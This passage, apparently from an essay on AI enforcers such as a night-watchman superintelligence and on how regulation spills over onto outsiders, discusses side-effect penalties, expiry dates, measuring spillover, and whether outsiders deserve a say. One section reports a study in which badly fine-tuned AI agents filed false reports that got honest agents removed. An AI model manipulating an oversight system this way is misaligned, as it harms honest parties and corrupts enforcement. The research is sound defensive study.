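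If all five parts worked, laboratories would have less reason to abandon lawful research for fear of what an inspector might see, and the police could not quietly reuse the system for something else. Preventing such reuse is as much a political problem as a technical one. The law allowed Singapore's government to give data from a contact-tracing app to the police, and better encryption would not have removed that legal power.

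Errors would still expose innocent people, because most alarms can be false when breaches are rare, as in content moderation. If the AI checked a million laboratories and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, about 1,000 innocent laboratories would face a fuller inspection, and their privacy would depend on what that inspection involved. A narrow question also does not stop a determined weapon-maker from moving to a country the inspector does not cover.

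### Penalties for side effects

Some AI researchers have tried to make systems avoid side effects without anyone having to list them. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the system a set of extra goals that it does not have to pursue. They then penalise it whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them. An action *a* in situation *s* earns

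*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)

Here *R* is the reward for the system's real task, *Qᵢ* is how well it could achieve extra goal *i* from then on, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The sums run over all the extra goals, and *λ* sets how cautious the system is.

Suppose there are two extra goals, and the system could score 10 on each by doing nothing. An action worth 0.5 for the real task would raise one score to 12 and lower the other to 5. The scores change by 7 in total, out of 20, so with *λ* = 1 the penalty is 0.35 and the action is still worth 0.15. With *λ* = 2 the action is worth −0.2, so the system does nothing. The penalty counts gains as much as losses, which discourages the system from acquiring power its task does not require.

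In small grid worlds, the method led simulated agents to avoid damage such as pushing a box into a corner it couldn't be moved out of, even when the extra goals were random. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in a more complicated game and found that a single random extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects, with a modest loss of performance.

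These penalties depend only on what the system itself could do later, so it could ruin other people's prospects without being penalised. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari et al., 2022) addresses this by having an agent consider how its actions would affect other agents' future welfare and ability to act. This is closer to what outsiders need from an enforcer, though it requires some idea of what they want.

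Deterrence causes a deeper difficulty, because an enforcer works by changing what other people do. To decide how much of that change is a side effect, its designers need a baseline, a description of what would have happened otherwise. Suppose they use the world as it was the day before a night watchman started. Every invasion it deterred would then count against it, as would every change other people had made since, so it would have a reason to prevent change of any kind.

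Attainable utility preservation compares each action with doing nothing for one step, which leaves out deterrence almost entirely. If the watchman did nothing for the next minute, no army would march, because every general would expect it to act a minute later. The penalty would be close to zero even though the watchman had changed every country's plans.

The designers could instead have the watchman simulate a world in which nobody had built it. That would capture its whole effect, but they would still have to say which parts were intended and which were side effects. Suppose the ban on war gives a weaker country an extra 15 per cent of the surplus from a trade deal, and the penalty counts this. The watchman could reduce the penalty by deterring war less well or by restoring the old terms, though its remit forbids interfering in trade. This kind of penalty is therefore better at restraining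 an enforcer's own clumsy or power-seeking acts than at limiting how others respond to them.

### Expiry dates and amendments

Legislators often put an expiry date on a power they distrust, but a later legislature can remove the date. In 2001, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020. An expiry date guarantees another debate, but by then the enforcer's supporters can cite several years of its work, and the people it affected abroad usually have no vote.

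An expiry date can even extend an enforcer's reach if the enforcer decides on renewal. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose privacy laws it considers adequate. According to ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, Britain's approval is the only one with an expiry date, which gives the EU more freedom to withdraw it if British law moves away from European law. British legislators therefore have to consider how the EU will react whenever they change their privacy rules. An expiry date would limit the enforcer's reach if the affected countries could refuse renewal.

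What happens when the watchman's term ends would influence negotiations long before then. A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* noted that any deal to replace the watchman would depend on what countries would get without a deal. If the watchman switched off, countries with strong armies could gain by refusing every replacement, and might put off long-term trade deals until they could threaten war again. If it carried on by default, the countries it favoured could refuse replacements instead.

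Amendments raise a similar problem of who decides. Forethought would let legitimate authorities send its nightwatchmen new rules, for instance after a vote by everyone or the discovery of a new way to destroy the universe. Politics would delay a correction on Earth, while one sent between galaxies could take millions of years to arrive, and until it did, a nightwatchman would enforce a rule that most people had rejected.

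Neither measure undoes a spillover that has already happened. A factory that bought new machines to meet a rule may keep them when the rule expires, and a state that copied the rule still has its own law.

### People who turn the enforcer on their rivals

None of these measures fully prevents outsiders and insiders from steering an enforcer. Any enforcer that acts on reports gives people a way to hurt their competitors. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that AI agents discover this without being taught. The researchers fine-tuned language models on bad advice and insecure code, then had them compete with well-behaved models in simulated markets. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and a report immediately removed its target. In two of the three simulations, the badly trained agents filed many false reports, and the system removed well-behaved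 agents nearly as fast as badly trained ones.

Checking each report helped. The most dependable design also gave every agent a reliability score that fell faster with each false report. An agent starts at 0.67. If true and false reports count equally, two of each leave it at 0.57, so it can mix lies with honest reports indefinitely. If the first false report counts three times as much as a true one and the second six times, the same four reports leave it at 0.29. This design came first or second in 11 of 12 tests, though no design was best in every test. The simulations did not include agents that tried to fool the model checking the reports.

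A government could do the same to an AI inspector by reporting a rival's vaccine factories as weapons plants. Even if the inspector cleared every factory, the visits might delay production and frighten investors. A narrow remit would not stop this, because the inspector would be doing only what its remit required.

### How to measure spillover

Evaluators most need to watch the effects that these measures don't prevent. They could compare outsiders exposed to an enforcer with similar outsiders who are not, before and after it starts, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

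Suppose an AI begins inspecting biology laboratories in one country. The exposed outsiders are foreign laboratories that work with the inspected ones, and the unexposed outsiders are similar foreign laboratories that do not. The exposed group ran 100 lawful virus projects before the inspections and 80 after, while the unexposed group went from 100 to 95. If both groups would have followed the same trend without the inspections, the inspections changed the exposed group's total by (80 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −15 projects.

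Researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years. Choosing at random where inspections begin, as Bogotá did with its police patrols, would be better still. Researchers should also decide beforehand what to measure for each route, such as how many outsiders adopt the rule, how much research moves abroad and how contract terms change. Otherwise they may test for dozens of spillovers and find one by chance.

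The comparison is inaccurate if the enforcer also affects the unexposed group. If 5 of the lost projects moved to the unexposed group, that group would have fallen to 90 without them. The inspections then caused a loss of only 10 projects in the exposed group, and the test overstates the loss by half. If laboratories in the unexposed group had copied the inspection rules and dropped projects, the test would have understated the loss.

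A global enforcer would expose everyone to its effects, leaving evaluators no unexposed group for comparison. They could compare the world before and after, but they could not separate the enforcer's effect from everything else that changed, especially if it started in the same years as other powerful AI systems. Introducing it country by country would help with a laboratory inspector. With a night watchman, it would leave some countries open to invasion while they waited. Their governments would also start preparing for its arrival, which would weaken the comparison.

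They could also compare countries that the enforcer should affect strongly with those it should affect weakly. If banning war changes trade mainly between strong and weak countries, deals between those countries should shift more than deals between equals. But this comparison would miss any effect that was the same everywhere, such as a generation under the enforcer becoming less able to judge which governments it could trust. The best time to measure an enforcer's spillovers is therefore while its territory is still small.

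### Whether outsiders have a complaint

If the evaluators find a large spillover, defenders of the Brussels effect would say that this alone wrongs nobody. Companies choose to sell in Europe, and a company that extends European rules to its customers in Kenya has decided that doing so is worthwhile. Outsiders often gain, too. Americans who keep their ChatGPT conversations out of training may owe that option partly to an Italian regulator. ITIF, a think tank that strongly opposes the spread of EU digital rules, cites a study in which countries with EU approval for data transfers increased their digital trade by up to 14 per cent.

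Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, reply that a company can comply with rules without consenting to them. Meta earns about a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has paid heavily for breaking European privacy law, so its compliance shows only that disobedience is expensive. They accuse Bradford of treating such compliance as approval of European values. The charge is a little unfair to Bradford, whose theory explains firms' behaviour mainly by self-interest, but the argument is a good answer to politicians who cite the spread of EU rules as proof that the world agrees with them. A company's choice is also weak evidence of what its customers would have chosen.

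The complaint that outsiders had no vote rests on the all-affected principle, which says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that this principle seems to require giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. People cannot know whom a decision will affect until they have made it, and the choice of which options to consider also affects people. Since such a broad vote is impractical, Goodin considers alternatives, such as limiting what a group may decide or having it compensate the outsiders it harms.

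Nozick thought that being affected by a decision doesn't entitle someone to a vote on it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer greatly affects all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Many philosophers prefer to give a say to those whom a decision coerces or binds. On that view, a Kenyan whose phone has the charging port that European rules require has little claim to a say, while an American forum that Ofcom fines has a stronger one. Both principles would give everyone on Earth a say over a night watchman AI, because it would affect and bind them all.

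ITIF argues that the pressure on poorer countries amounts to coercion, or "regulatory imperialism". India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa all adopted laws modelled on the GDPR, but when ITIF wrote, none had the EU's approval for free data transfers, so they had taken on the burden of European rules without the main commercial benefit. Of the 16 approvals then in force, only Argentina's and Uruguay's went to countries in the Global South. The EU published a draft approval for Brazil in September 2025.

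ITIF's evidence of economic harm is much weaker. It cites an estimate that restrictions on data reduced South Africa's output by 9.1 per cent between 2013 and 2018. Such restrictions may well be costly, but these cannot have been copied from the GDPR, which took effect only in May 2018.

Pressure can also pass through a country's own companies, which may lobby for a strict standard they already meet. If Guatemala's AI exporters persuaded its government to copy the AI Act, Guatemala's elected legislators would be passing a law designed by officials whom Guatemalans did not elect. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, warn that rules which spread this way may not suit countries with different economies, customs and capacity to enforce them. By "Global Majority" they mean marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania.

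Such countries can also define AI risks for themselves. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy has its own classification of risks, which includes environmental damage and the loss of local knowledge and identity, neither of which has an equivalent category in the EU's classification. But as Okolo and Raji note, the strategy is not binding, so an African company that depends on European customers will probably still put the European rules first.

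Defenders also reply that a decision not to regulate affects outsiders too. The woman in Leeds had no vote on whether Texas should allow sexualised images of her. If everyone affected by a rule deserves a say, so does everyone affected by its absence. The all-affected principle is therefore not enough by itself to show that an enforcer should act only within its own jurisdiction.

### A voice or a right to refuse

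Modest procedures would answer much of the complaint about rules that spread through trade. Members of the World Trade Organization already have to give notice of many draft product rules and consider other members' comments. The EU could go further by estimating what a digital law would cost poorer countries, publishing the estimate before the vote and explaining in writing why it rejected their objections. The EU could then no longer say it had not known about the costs to Guatemala, though Guatemala would still have no vote. These steps would help only if Guatemala had enough experts to respond, so the EU might have to pay for some.

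Mei and Broyde write mainly about AI that American public bodies use. They argue that communities such as tribal governments and tenant councils should not only be consulted about such systems but be able to accept, contest or refuse them. Individuals should also be able to refuse a system that threatens their freedom of conscience, without waiting for it to harm them. If the same idea were applied to companies, a developer might have to tell a foreign business which country's rules its model contains and, where lawful, offer a version without them.

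A right to refuse has value only if people can bear the consequences of using it, and a game shop that depends on one payment company may not be able to. Outsiders who depend on one supplier therefore need an alternative more than a formal right.

Allowing refusal would also defeat an enforcer meant to stop catastrophes, because people making engineered viruses would be among the most eager to refuse inspection. Countries that cannot refuse have a stronger claim to a say in how the enforcer is governed. They could have seats on the panel that interprets its remit, a right to challenge the enforcer's decisions, and compensation when it harms them by mistake. The 2025 night-watchman proposal gives the major powers the leading role in writing and amending the remit, which leaves most countries with none of these guarantees.

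The United Nations had to add a right of this kind to a system that already applied worldwide. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and every member state had to freeze his assets. He had no hearing and could not see the evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the European regulation that froze his assets, because it denied him any real chance to defend himself. The following year, after courts outside its control had begun refusing to carry out its decisions, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless the committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the Council. Kadi came off the list in 2012.
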